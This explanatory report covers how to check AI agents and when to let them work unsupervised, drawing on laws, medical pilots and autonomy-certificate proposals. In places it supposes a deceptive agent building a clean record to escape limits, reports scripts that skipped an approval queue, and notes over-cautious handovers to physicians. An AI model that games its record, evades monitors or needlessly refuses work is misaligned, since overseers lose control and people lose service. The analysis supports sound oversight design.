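A different model helps, though less than one might expect. Models from different companies learn from overlapping data, and some descend from a common ancestor. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. He also cites two experiments from 2026:

- Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 models, write 48 versions of one program. Many versions failed on the same inputs, mostly where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.
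- Nogueira and colleagues compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

Fixed tests don't depend on what looks normal to a model. A rule that rejects a repeated invoice number will stop a double payment however convincing the supplier's reminder is. But a fixed test catches only the errors it was written to catch. If the model writes the tests, they can reflect its own assumptions, because it may test for what it already expects the program to do.

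Only the company can decide what the rules should be. It might want to pay a struggling supplier before delivery, and no checker can work that out from the invoices.

### Measuring independence

Suppose 2% of the agent's payments are wrong. A check that catches 80% of the errors leaves 0.4% of payments wrong. If the checker misses the same kinds of errors as the agent and catches only 30%, 1.4% remain wrong. On 800 payments a month, the first check leaves about three wrong payments and the second about eleven. Neither meets the company's limit of 1 wrong payment in 1,000, which would require catching 95% of the errors.

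The weaker checker can easily look like the stronger one. Suppose a fifth of the invoices are hard to read, and the agent gets 10% of those wrong and none of the others, for an overall error rate of 2%. The checker would miss 70% of errors on hard invoices and 7.5% on the others. If testers plant errors evenly across all the invoices, the checker appears to catch 80% of errors. But the agent's real errors are all on hard invoices, where the checker catches only 30%.

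Ghanem expresses this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed in 1985 for teams of human programmers. Let b(x) be the chance that the agent makes an error on invoice x, and t(x) the chance that the checker would miss an error there. If the two fail independently on any given invoice, then

P(error gets through) = average b × average t + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when both do badly on the same invoices. Here the product of the averages is 2% × 20%, or 0.4%, and the covariance adds 1 percentage point, for a total of 1.4%.

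To measure independence, Ghanem proposes the ratio

ρ = miss rate on the agent's own errors / miss rate on errors planted independently

A value of 1 means that the agent and the checker fail independently, and higher values mean that they tend to fail together. For this checker, ρ is 70% / 20%, or 3.5. A value below 1 is possible if the checker is especially good where the agent is weak.

The result depends on which errors the testers plant. If they had planted errors only in hard invoices, the checker would have missed 70% of both sets and ρ would be 1, although it would still be a bad checker. Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each class of fault, and the company should also look at the miss rates. It can also have a clerk and a different model look for the same errors. If they also miss many, the errors may be hard for anyone to find.

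Measuring ρ takes a lot of outside work. At a 2% error rate, the company would have to audit about 5,000 invoices to find 100 of the agent's errors, and that many invoices take more than six months to arrive. The auditors can't use the checker to find the errors, because they need to know which ones it missed. Ghanem also recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes.

People's errors aren't always independent either. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written by people working separately, often failed on the same inputs. A clerk who sees the agent's decision before opening the invoice may also repeat the agent's mistake. Ghanem suggests having reviewers record their own judgment first, which would be easy to try on a sample of payments.

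### The cost of false alarms

A checker could catch every error by flagging every payment, so the catch rate alone isn't enough to judge it. Suppose both checkers above also flag 5% of correct payments.

| Per 800 payments | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments caught | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| Wrong payments missed | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| Correct payments flagged | 39.2 | 39.2 |
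| Share of alarms that are real | 25% | 11% |

If a clerk spends ten minutes on each alarm, the better checker takes up almost nine hours of the clerk's time a month, and the worse one takes up more than seven. The worse checker saves hardly any time and catches far fewer errors. A clerk who finds that eight or nine out of ten alarms are false may also stop investigating them properly.

The agent could deal with the alarms itself, but then a false alarm can create a new error. If it "corrects" a payment that was already right, it may pay twice or cancel money that it owed. The final error rate is

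e(1 − cr) + (1 − e)fd

where e is the original error rate, c the share of errors the checker catches, r the share of caught errors that the agent repairs, f the share of correct payments it flags, and d the share of those that it spoils. Suppose the agent repairs everything it catches but spoils one in ten of the correct payments it flags. With the better checker, the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.9%. With the worse one, it falls only to about 1.9%. If the agent spoiled more than about one in eight, using the worse checker would leave the company with more errors than having no check at all.

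### Where self-correction is enough

In Ghanem's framework, a checker built on the same model as the agent doesn't make the work any more verifiable, however many copies the company runs. Self-correction can still lower the error rate, and even a check that catches 30% of errors prevents some bad payments. But the framework is right about evidence, because the company needs an outside check to measure that rate. It can test the agent and its self-checks together as one system, and if they do well enough, people won't have to review every payment.

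The amount of outside checking an agent still needs depends on the task. Self-correction can replace most item-by-item review when a fixed test covers nearly everything that matters, as with matching sums or rejecting repeated invoice numbers. The agent can try again until it passes, as long as it can't change the test and has to report every attempt. The company still needs to audit a sample, mainly to find requirements that the test left out.

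Most programming and data analysis is only partly testable. An agent can find crashes and broken calculations by running its work, and current agents are often good at fixing them. It is much less likely to notice that it has answered the wrong question or left out a case. Someone else has to choose the final tests and examine at least a sample of the results. The coding sessions also suggest the software should require a check after the last edit instead of leaving it to the agent.

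For work that depends on judgment, such as interpreting an experiment or designing a chart, an agent's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is good. Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. There are exceptions, such as a basic chart-making task that Epoch AI removed from its tests because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. People found out how good the charts were by judging them, and they would need to do the same for any new kind of work.

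Payments that the company can't recall need an outside check before the money leaves. Where fraud is possible, that check shouldn't rely on documents the fraudster may have supplied.

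## How do laws and standards define autonomy, and when do they allow unsupervised operation?

The invoice company can set its own limit on wrong payments because it mostly risks its own money. When an AI system drives on public roads or renews prescriptions, other people bear the risk, so lawmakers and regulators usually decide when it may work alone. General AI laws and standards mention autonomy mainly to describe which systems they cover. Rules for cars and medicine come much closer to a test of whether a system may work unsupervised.

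### Definitions that decide what a law covers

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as some independence of action from human involvement and capability to operate without human intervention. The Act therefore combines at least two senses of the word, since "designed to operate" suggests granted autonomy and the recital also refers to capability.

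Mixing them does little harm here because the autonomy condition is so easy to meet. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 exclude systems designed to work only with full manual human involvement. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. A chatbot that only drafts letters therefore meets the condition, and so does the invoice agent, even while a clerk approves every transfer.

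The Act's inference requirement excludes far more systems than its autonomy requirement does. The recital leaves out software that follows only rules people wrote to carry out operations automatically. A simple program that pays invoices that match orders would therefore fall outside the Act even if it ran unsupervised all night, while the closely supervised invoice agent would be covered.

For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to override its output and stop it, and the oversight must suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. A person doesn't always have to approve each action. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. In most of these cases, two people must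 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Paying a company's suppliers isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't oblige the invoice company to keep its clerk.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a very similar definition of an AI system, which it revised in 2023. But it puts autonomy in a separate sentence, saying that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", so a system with almost no autonomy can still count as AI. The OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum includes both capability and permission, describing autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement, once people have delegated autonomy to it and automated the process. In their survey of research on agents, Lassiter and Bent define autonomy more simply as the capacity to operate without external guidance, which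 leaves out delegation.

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, is much stricter. It reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its goals or its intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that performs its entire mission without help is one step lower, at "full automation". Even if the invoice agent had paid bills for a year without a clerk, it would still be only fully automated. To be autonomous, it would need to be able to adopt a new purpose, such as investing the company's spare cash, without anyone controlling or overseeing the change. The standard calls "autonomous" a misnomer for current AI systems because even the most advanced ones don't govern themselves. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines autonomy similarly strictly.

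If a customer's contract banned suppliers from using "autonomous AI systems", the ban would cover almost every AI product under the EU's reading and possibly none under ISO's.

### Levels that describe how a car is meant to work

The best-known scale of autonomy is J3016, SAE International's standard for driving automation. Several scales for AI agents borrow its structure. The 2021 edition of J3016 advises against the word "autonomous", for much the same reason as ISO, and uses the term "driving automation" instead.

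| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who handles the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | The driver and the system share the work | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | The system | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | The system, in stated conditions | The system | A person, who must be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | The system, in stated conditions | The system | The system |
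| 5 | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system | The system |

The fallback is what happens when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. At Level 3, the car signals a person to take over, while at Level 4 it must bring itself to a stable stop without human help, for instance by pulling over.

A manufacturer assigns the level according to how it intends the feature to work, and the standard doesn't require anyone to measure how well the feature performs. A prototype designed for Level 4 is a Level 4 vehicle even during early tests, with an engineer behind the wheel ready to take over. A Level 2 system that drives 10,000 miles without needing a correction is still Level 2, because its maker expects the driver to watch the road. Since the standard only describes the levels, a Level 4 car can be more dangerous than a Level 2 car with an attentive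 driver.

This makes J3016 a scale of granted autonomy, like that of Feng and colleagues. It is most useful for getting the maker to state who handles the fallback, which many claims about AI agents leave out. If the invoice agent loses access to the delivery records at two in the morning, the company should know in advance whether the agent will hold its payments or rely on a clerk to respond. If it relies on a clerk and none is on duty, it has no fallback, whatever level its maker assigns it.

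### The UK's self-driving test

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a safety requirement that the SAE levels lack. Under section 1, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if it was designed or adapted to travel autonomously using a particular feature, and if it can do so "safely and legally" using that feature.

The Act defines "autonomously", "safely" and "legally" separately. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. It travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if the risk of its committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The result may vary with place and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways but fail in city centres.

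| Part of the test | Closest idea in this reference | The invoice agent, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intends the feature to let the vehicle travel autonomously | Granted autonomy | The company means it to pay bills without a clerk |
| Equipment controls the vehicle, and no individual monitors it ready to intervene | Exercised autonomy | No clerk is watching the payments go out |
| It is capable of doing this safely and legally | Capability, with a standard for how well | It can pay correctly and within the law at an acceptable error rate |
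| The assessment depends on location and circumstances | Operating conditions | It passes for domestic invoices and fails for foreign ones |

The Act treats autonomy and safety as separate requirements. A car that drives dangerously with nobody monitoring it still travels autonomously, but it fails the test because it doesn't travel safely.

The monitoring condition is also more precise than "without human involvement". A car isn't travelling autonomously if an engineer in a control room is watching its video feed, ready to brake. It probably is if the engineer only answers when the car asks which lane to use after an accident, since the engineer isn't monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The monitor must be an individual, so if a second AI system watched the invoice agent's payments and blocked suspicious ones, the agent would still be autonomous in the Act's sense. A company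 should find out whether a rule counts such a system as supervision before replacing a clerk with one.

To set a benchmark for "acceptably safe", the Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles and take it into account when assessing a vehicle. According to the *Explanatory Notes* (2024), the principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The law firm SHMA quotes a second aim from the same section, that road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without these vehicles. Careful and competent drivers presumably crash less than drivers overall, who include drunk, tired and distracted people. So the benchmark is stricter than the average death rate used in RAND's calculation of 275 million test miles. It is also harder to express as a number, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics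 for careful drivers.

A vehicle can meet the test without anyone knowing that it does. The government verifies this when it assesses and authorises the vehicle. An authorisation must also specify how a feature works. SHMA explains that some features drive only part of a journey and need a "user in charge", while others do not need one. This difference again depends on who handles the fallback.

None of this was in force when the Act received Royal Assent in May 2024, and the government can't authorise vehicles until the safety principles take effect. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. It also said companies could run small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. Those permits don't require a vehicle to have passed the Act's self-driving test,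 so on that timetable Britain would be trying out driverless services before anyone has applied the test.

### A diagnosis without a clinician

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made this kind of decision much earlier, in April 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the agency had authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result.

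The evidence came from a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known diabetic eye disease at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff photographed participants' eyes after a few hours of training, because the system was meant for clinics without an eye specialist. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers compared those grades with the system's results.

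Of the 819 people the researchers could analyse, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected 173 of them, or 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5%. The researchers had recruited extra people at high risk, and after they adjusted for this the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%. Both were above the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted detection rate ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be below its target.

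The system therefore missed about one case in eight. That would be a terrible record for an agent that pays invoices, but it was acceptable here because the harm from both kinds of error is limited and fairly well understood. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, who finds nothing serious. A patient whose disease is missed should be screened again in 12 months, and the disease usually develops slowly. Many people with diabetes also don't get the yearly eye examination that doctors recommend, and for them a system that finds seven cases in eight is a big improvement over no examination.

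Like the trial, the permission covered only adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, photographed with a particular camera. The developer had stopped changing the software before the trial began, so the trial tested the version that clinics would use. The system can only refer the patient, recommend another screening in a year, or report that the images aren't good enough, and it doesn't treat anyone. This closely matches verified unsupervised operation, because the version, task and conditions were stated and the researchers chose the pass marks before they saw the results.

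### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is instead trying an approach that grants limited permission first and gathers much of the evidence under it. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary from *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that the pilot initially covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

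The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms for a system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and laboratory tests. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system approves it for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, the system passes the patient to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

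Utah's licensing division agrees not to enforce certain rules, including those on practising without a licence, as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms of the agreement. The state doesn't certify that what Doctronic does is safe, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) calls each agreement of this kind "a controlled test". Patients can still sue. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician's name stays on every prescription.

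Physicians' reviews become lighter as the pilot goes on. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, October 2026) reported a second, bolder pilot with a similar plan. In it, a system from Nolla Health issues first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, for 250 patients | A physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it, for 100 patients |
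| Second | Physicians review every decision afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | The system prescribes alone and a physician reviews its work daily, for 500 patients |
| Third | Physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month | Physicians review a sample each week |

In the first stage, the system has hardly any autonomy in the UK Act's sense, because a person reviews each decision before it affects the patient. In the second, the patient may already have the drug when a physician finds the mistake. That later review is useful for measuring errors and may limit the harm from a 90-day supply, but it can't prevent the first dose.

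The legal basis is also unsettled. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and it later set up a joint working group with the board. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. A regulator's decision not to act is much weaker permission than IDx-DR received,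 and it isn't evidence of how well the system works.

### What the first results can support

After about three months, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

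The state published five months of results in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 69% of the handovers were appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

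Of every 1,000 requests, 720 would be recommended for renewal, and the physician would have wanted more information about about 65 of those. The other 280 would be handed over, about 87 of them unnecessarily. Under direct approval, the 65 renewals would go to the pharmacy unless something else stopped them. Most may be harmless. In its three-month update, the office rated the disagreements reported by then as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk".

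The state also gives a more flattering figure, that either the first or a second physician found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. A fairer method would also have sent some of the renewals the first physician approved to a second, who might have objected to a few. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a better comparison by reporting that physicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other.

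TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* notes that the physicians in that comparison judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new medicine, the reviewer might never learn of it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Utah has started an independent review. Contacting some patients afresh and tracking their outcomes would be especially useful in that review, because agreement between a physician and an AI system is only indirect evidence that a renewal was safe.

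The original agreement named several benchmarks, including how often physicians agreed with the system, but set no passing scores. For the newer pilots, the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* require at least 95% agreement and no case in which the system missed a condition that should have stopped it. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall short of the 95% threshold and its 97% rate would meet it, so a rule of this kind also has to specify whose agreement counts.

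The office has also tightened Doctronic's terms. Originally, the whole list of drugs advanced together after the first 250 patients. Now each group of medications advances separately, after physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions within it and the office has given its approval. This is sensible because the list runs from vitamin D to blood thinners, and a good record with one is poor evidence about the other. If all 250 prescriptions in a group were free of serious errors, the state could be 95% confident that the rate of such errors was below about 1.2%, provided the cases were independent. They may not be, since Doctronic says many patients come back for a second or third prescription. An error rate of 1.2%, or 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals, might be acceptable for vitamins but too high for blood thinners.

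Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the office has to decide on any extension. The slow start is not a sign of failure, because under the state's rule, the pilot can't advance if it misses a benchmark. A pilot that advanced on a fixed date regardless of results would be of little use as a test.

### What carries over to general-purpose agents

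The eye-disease trial was possible because the task was narrow, the consequences of errors were well understood, and the software stayed the same. General-purpose agents often meet none of these conditions.

The retinal system has only a few possible outputs, so 819 people were enough to estimate how often it gets each one wrong. An agent with a web browser and a company's email account might have to book a flight or negotiate a lease, and no trial could sample everything people will ask of it. The UK Act's approach still works here, because it assesses a vehicle for particular places and circumstances. The invoice company can do the same by authorising its agent only for domestic invoices and having the harness refuse everything else. It would then be testing a narrow agent built from a general model. Nolla Health takes this approach and says its system can choose only from treatment pathways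 approved in advance.

Error limits from medical screening are harder to apply to agents because the harm from an agent's errors varies more. A missed case of eye disease matters about equally at every clinic, but an agent's mistaken email could cause slight embarrassment or reveal a customer's medical records. Separate error limits for different kinds of action are therefore even more important for agents, and Utah's grouping of drugs is a rough step in that direction.

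Changes to AI systems after review are already becoming a problem in medicine. Doctronic's proposal, part of its signed agreement, includes regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety settings, and feedback loops that use clinical outcomes to train the AI. These may well improve the system, but physicians' earlier reviews would then be evidence about an older version. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, also warns of "scope creep". She expects that once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. General-purpose agents have the same problem more often, since their underlying models change every few months.

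The benchmark "as safe as a careful and competent human driver" adapts well to the invoice agent, which could be held to the standard of a careful and competent clerk. To use that standard, the company would have to find out how many wrong payments such a clerk makes, and few companies have measured that. The company could start by comparing clerks with one another, as Utah did with physicians. Two clerks could process the same 500 invoices separately, and the company could examine every case where they differed and a sample where they agreed.

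Official guidance on agents has so far let organisations decide how reliable an agent must be before it works unsupervised. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework treats an agent's autonomy largely as something an organisation chooses, and advises limiting the agent's tools and access to what the job needs. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, and warns that people who approve requests all day may come to trust the agent too much. It also recommends testing agents before deployment, introducing them gradually and monitoring them afterwards. This is good advice, and it would probably have caught a clerk who approved payments fifty at a time, but the framework sets no error rate below which an agent may operate without human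 approval.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began with security. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative to develop standards for them. NIST also published a concept paper on how organisations can identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. Such standards would help the invoice company prove which agent sent a payment and stop it from exceeding its permissions. But they concern granted autonomy and authentication, so an agent could comply with all of them and still pay an invoice for ten chairs that never arrived.

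Outside fields with their own regulator, the law often neither forbids a company from running an agent unsupervised nor specifies what evidence would be enough to justify it. Researchers have proposed filling this gap with certificates for agents. Until such a scheme exists, the invoice company has to choose its own error limit, and its suppliers have no say in it.

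## How should permission to run unsupervised be granted, limited and withdrawn?

Where no regulator decides, a company has to write its own rules for running an agent unsupervised. Researchers have proposed several approaches, but few organisations have tried them. Under most proposals, permission covers a particular agent doing a particular job, and ends when either changes. The proposals differ on how much weight to give an agent's good record. Some researchers think no record could justify removing human control altogether.

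### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy and propose "autonomy certificates", digital documents that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Other developers and other agents could read it. The issuer might be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

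The process would work like this:

1. The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case".
2. The issuer runs its own private tests to see whether the agent behaves as the case describes.
3. If it does, the issuer grants a certificate for that level. If not, it asks for a revised agent or a revised case.
4. If the developer later changes the agent or its environment, the developer has to apply again, though the issuer could review a minor change more quickly.

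In an autonomy case, which is modelled on a safety case, the developer argues with evidence that the agent operates at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. For an L4 invoice agent, the developer would have to show that the agent always stops for the clerk before it pays. A safety case for the whole payment system could then use that result.

Certificates could also help developers combine agents from different companies. A team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

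However, an autonomy case shows that an agent asks for approval without showing that its decisions are correct. An agent that pays twice whenever a supplier sends a reminder can still earn an L4 certificate, and the clerk has to catch the mistakes. The problem is worse at L5, the top of the scale, because every agent is "no higher than L5" and the certificate requires no evidence. Certificates are therefore more useful for keeping agents below full autonomy than for deciding which ones should have it. To decide that, the issuer would also need evidence about errors. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers test long-term planning more rigorously in L4 and L5 agents, but they set no standard for it.

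### Ladders that demand a record

*ARC*, the governance scheme for robots, asks for more evidence. Its final layer, "Levels of Earned Autonomy", grants permission to one robot for one kind of task at one site. The robot starts with provisional permission and works under supervision. To earn "conditional autonomy" near people in a care home, it would need:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site
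- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of its behaviour
- a correct fallback in at least 98% of cases
- no unresolved injury or near miss.

When something goes wrong, the robot follows a fixed fallback routine. It secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. If the problem goes away by luck before the robot has followed the routine, the lucky recovery counts against the robot. The invoice agent would similarly hold the payment, record the reason, tell the clerk and wait.

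The thresholds are less strict than they look. A limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours. But at 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. To show with the same confidence that its true rate is within the limit, the robot would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Wybe Labs, which wrote the scheme, presents the thresholds as informed proposals that should be revised using deployment data.

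The intervention rate also depends on how closely the supervisor watches. A supervisor who isn't watching will never intervene, so the robot will have a perfect record even if it makes mistakes. A ladder like this needs an independent check of what went wrong, such as an audit or a count of later complaints.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a separate ladder for each kind of action, because hundreds of clean service restarts are not evidence that an agent can replace passwords safely. The company should record every proposal, including those people rejected or never answered, any changes people made, and the outcome. The changes matter because if a clerk corrected the account number on every payment before approving it, the agent would have a 100% approval rate even though it would have sent all the money to the wrong place. One practitioner has suggested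 promoting an agent when people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, but Jarmak notes that no measurement supports that figure.

Some actions happen too rarely to provide the evidence needed to let an agent do them unsupervised. If the invoice company changes a supplier's bank details 20 times a year, it would take 15 years to collect the 299 clean trials that would rule out an error rate above 1 in 100. Jarmak argues that when a serious failure is this hard to rule out, the agent can't earn more autonomy from its local record, however clean. Such actions stay above a permanent "approval floor", where a person must always authorise them.

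### What satellite agents have earned so far

In October 2026, Angelidis and colleagues applied a ladder of this kind to agents that analyse satellite images after disasters. They specified the evidence that each of Feng and colleagues' five levels would require, and compared those requirements with what twelve benchmark studies had reported.

| Level | The agent's job | Evidence it needs | What the studies support |
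|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Finds images and answers simple questions | It reports when no suitable image exists | Partly supported |
| L2 | Drafts a flood map for an analyst to edit | The map is accurate and shows its uncertainty | Partly supported |
| L3 | Runs a longer analysis with checkpoints | It succeeds repeatedly on past emergencies and declines when it should | Short analyses only |
| L4 | Produces a finished map for approval | It agrees with analysts during live events, and others can reproduce its claims | Not supported |
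| L5 | Acts without approval | Normal quality control rejects few of its maps over a set period | Minor tasks only, such as screening out cloudy images |

They concluded that current evidence justifies only assistive roles (L1 and L2). No agent had formally passed even the first stage of their testing plan, because no benchmark reported both pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k runs, and how well agents declined impossible requests.

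The ability to decline matters because satellite images often can't answer the question. Cloud may cover the flooded area, or no satellite may have passed over since the flood. A confident wrong map could send rescuers to the wrong place. Only three of the twelve benchmarks included impossible tasks. On one of those three, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on the solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the impossible ones, while OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90%. Across the three benchmarks, skill at solvable tasks didn't reliably predict skill at declining impossible ones.

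Letting an agent review its own work didn't solve the problem. On another benchmark, two rounds of self-review raised the share of questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly from 40% to 64.5%, but this was because it answered more of them. About 72% of the answers it gave were right before the reviews, and about 71% afterwards.

These models are old, and newer ones may decline more sensibly. The verdict on L4 is also based more on missing tests than on observed failures, since nobody had published a trial in which such an agent shadowed analysts or replayed past emergencies. An agent might already be good enough for L4, but on this view it still shouldn't have permission, because an emergency service has no way to know whether it is good enough.

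### A good record under a fixed ceiling

If the last step of a permission ladder removes every limit, an agent can gain unlimited authority by building a good record, even if that record doesn't reflect how it will behave later. An invoice agent that meant to steal would do best to pay every bill correctly until the company stopped limiting its payments. An honest agent can also look safer than it is. After it has handled a thousand ordinary invoices, the company still doesn't know what it will do with one that contains hidden instructions from a fraudster.

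Zhang and Zhang (July 2026) therefore argue in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that an agent's record can help decide how much authority it has within a limit, but should never raise the limit itself. They add that the agent often helps to create its own record, because task results, tests and logs may all come from the session that benefits from them.

In their scheme, a user who grants permission sets a ceiling B, the full set of effects the agent could ever be allowed to have under that grant. At time t, the authority actually in force is

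P_t = P_t^prop ∩ B

where P_t^prop is the authority the system proposes, and the symbol ∩ keeps only what falls within both sets. Authority can shrink at any time. It can grow only when specified evidence supports the increase, and only up to B. To go further, the user has to issue a new grant. If the invoice agent's ceiling is £5,000 and its excellent record leads the system to propose £8,000, the limit stays at £5,000.

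Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can take its effects past the ceiling if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and never underestimates what an action will do, and if any helper agents also stay within the ceiling. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the record. Even if the agent forges all of it, its authority can rise only to B, which the user has already accepted. A ladder with no ceiling guarantees only the limit of the highest step the agent can reach through its own conduct, even if it is on a low step today.

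The company should therefore set the ceiling according to how much damage it could tolerate from an untrustworthy agent. Limits below the ceiling reduce the damage from ordinary mistakes. For those limits to work against a deceptive agent too, the company has to tie each increase to something the agent can't produce, such as an outside audit or a manager's signature.

The argument is formal, and Zhang and Zhang report no measurements. They acknowledge that the ceiling is hard to choose, because a high one protects little and a low one interrupts useful work. Their assumption about the monitor is also hard to meet. Jarmak describes building a queue meant to hold an agent's actions until a person approved them. An audit later found scripts that went ahead without approval when a required component was missing.

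Another objection is that a manager impressed by the agent's record can still issue a new grant with a higher ceiling. The scheme can't prevent this, but it requires a person to make the decision openly, which gives the company a chance to demand better evidence than the agent's own logs.

### What should end a grant

Zhang and Zhang also want each grant to list the changes it can survive. Any other change suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, however small that action is. They describe six kinds of change to watch for:

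| What changes | The invoice agent, for instance |
|---|---|
| The model, instructions or memory | The provider replaces the model |
| Tools and access | An engineer connects the agent to a second bank |
| Delegation | The agent starts passing foreign invoices to a helper agent |
| Task or phase | It moves from paying bills to closing the year's accounts |
| Trusted content | It saves a line from a supplier's email as a lasting rule |
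| Enforcement | Someone switches off the check for repeated invoices |

The move to year-end accounts is easy to overlook because the model and tools may stay the same. Zhang and Zhang don't want every change to end a grant. A rule that cancelled permission whenever any file changed would catch everything but also reject many harmless updates.

*ARC* makes some withdrawals automatic. A robot that stops meeting its conditions loses its earned status and drops one level without a human decision. A near miss suspends the grant, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it. Acting before investigating will sometimes suspend a safe robot, but waiting would leave a dangerous one running during the investigation. The scheme also sets lower limits for robots that learn at work, because such a robot may be quite different after a month.

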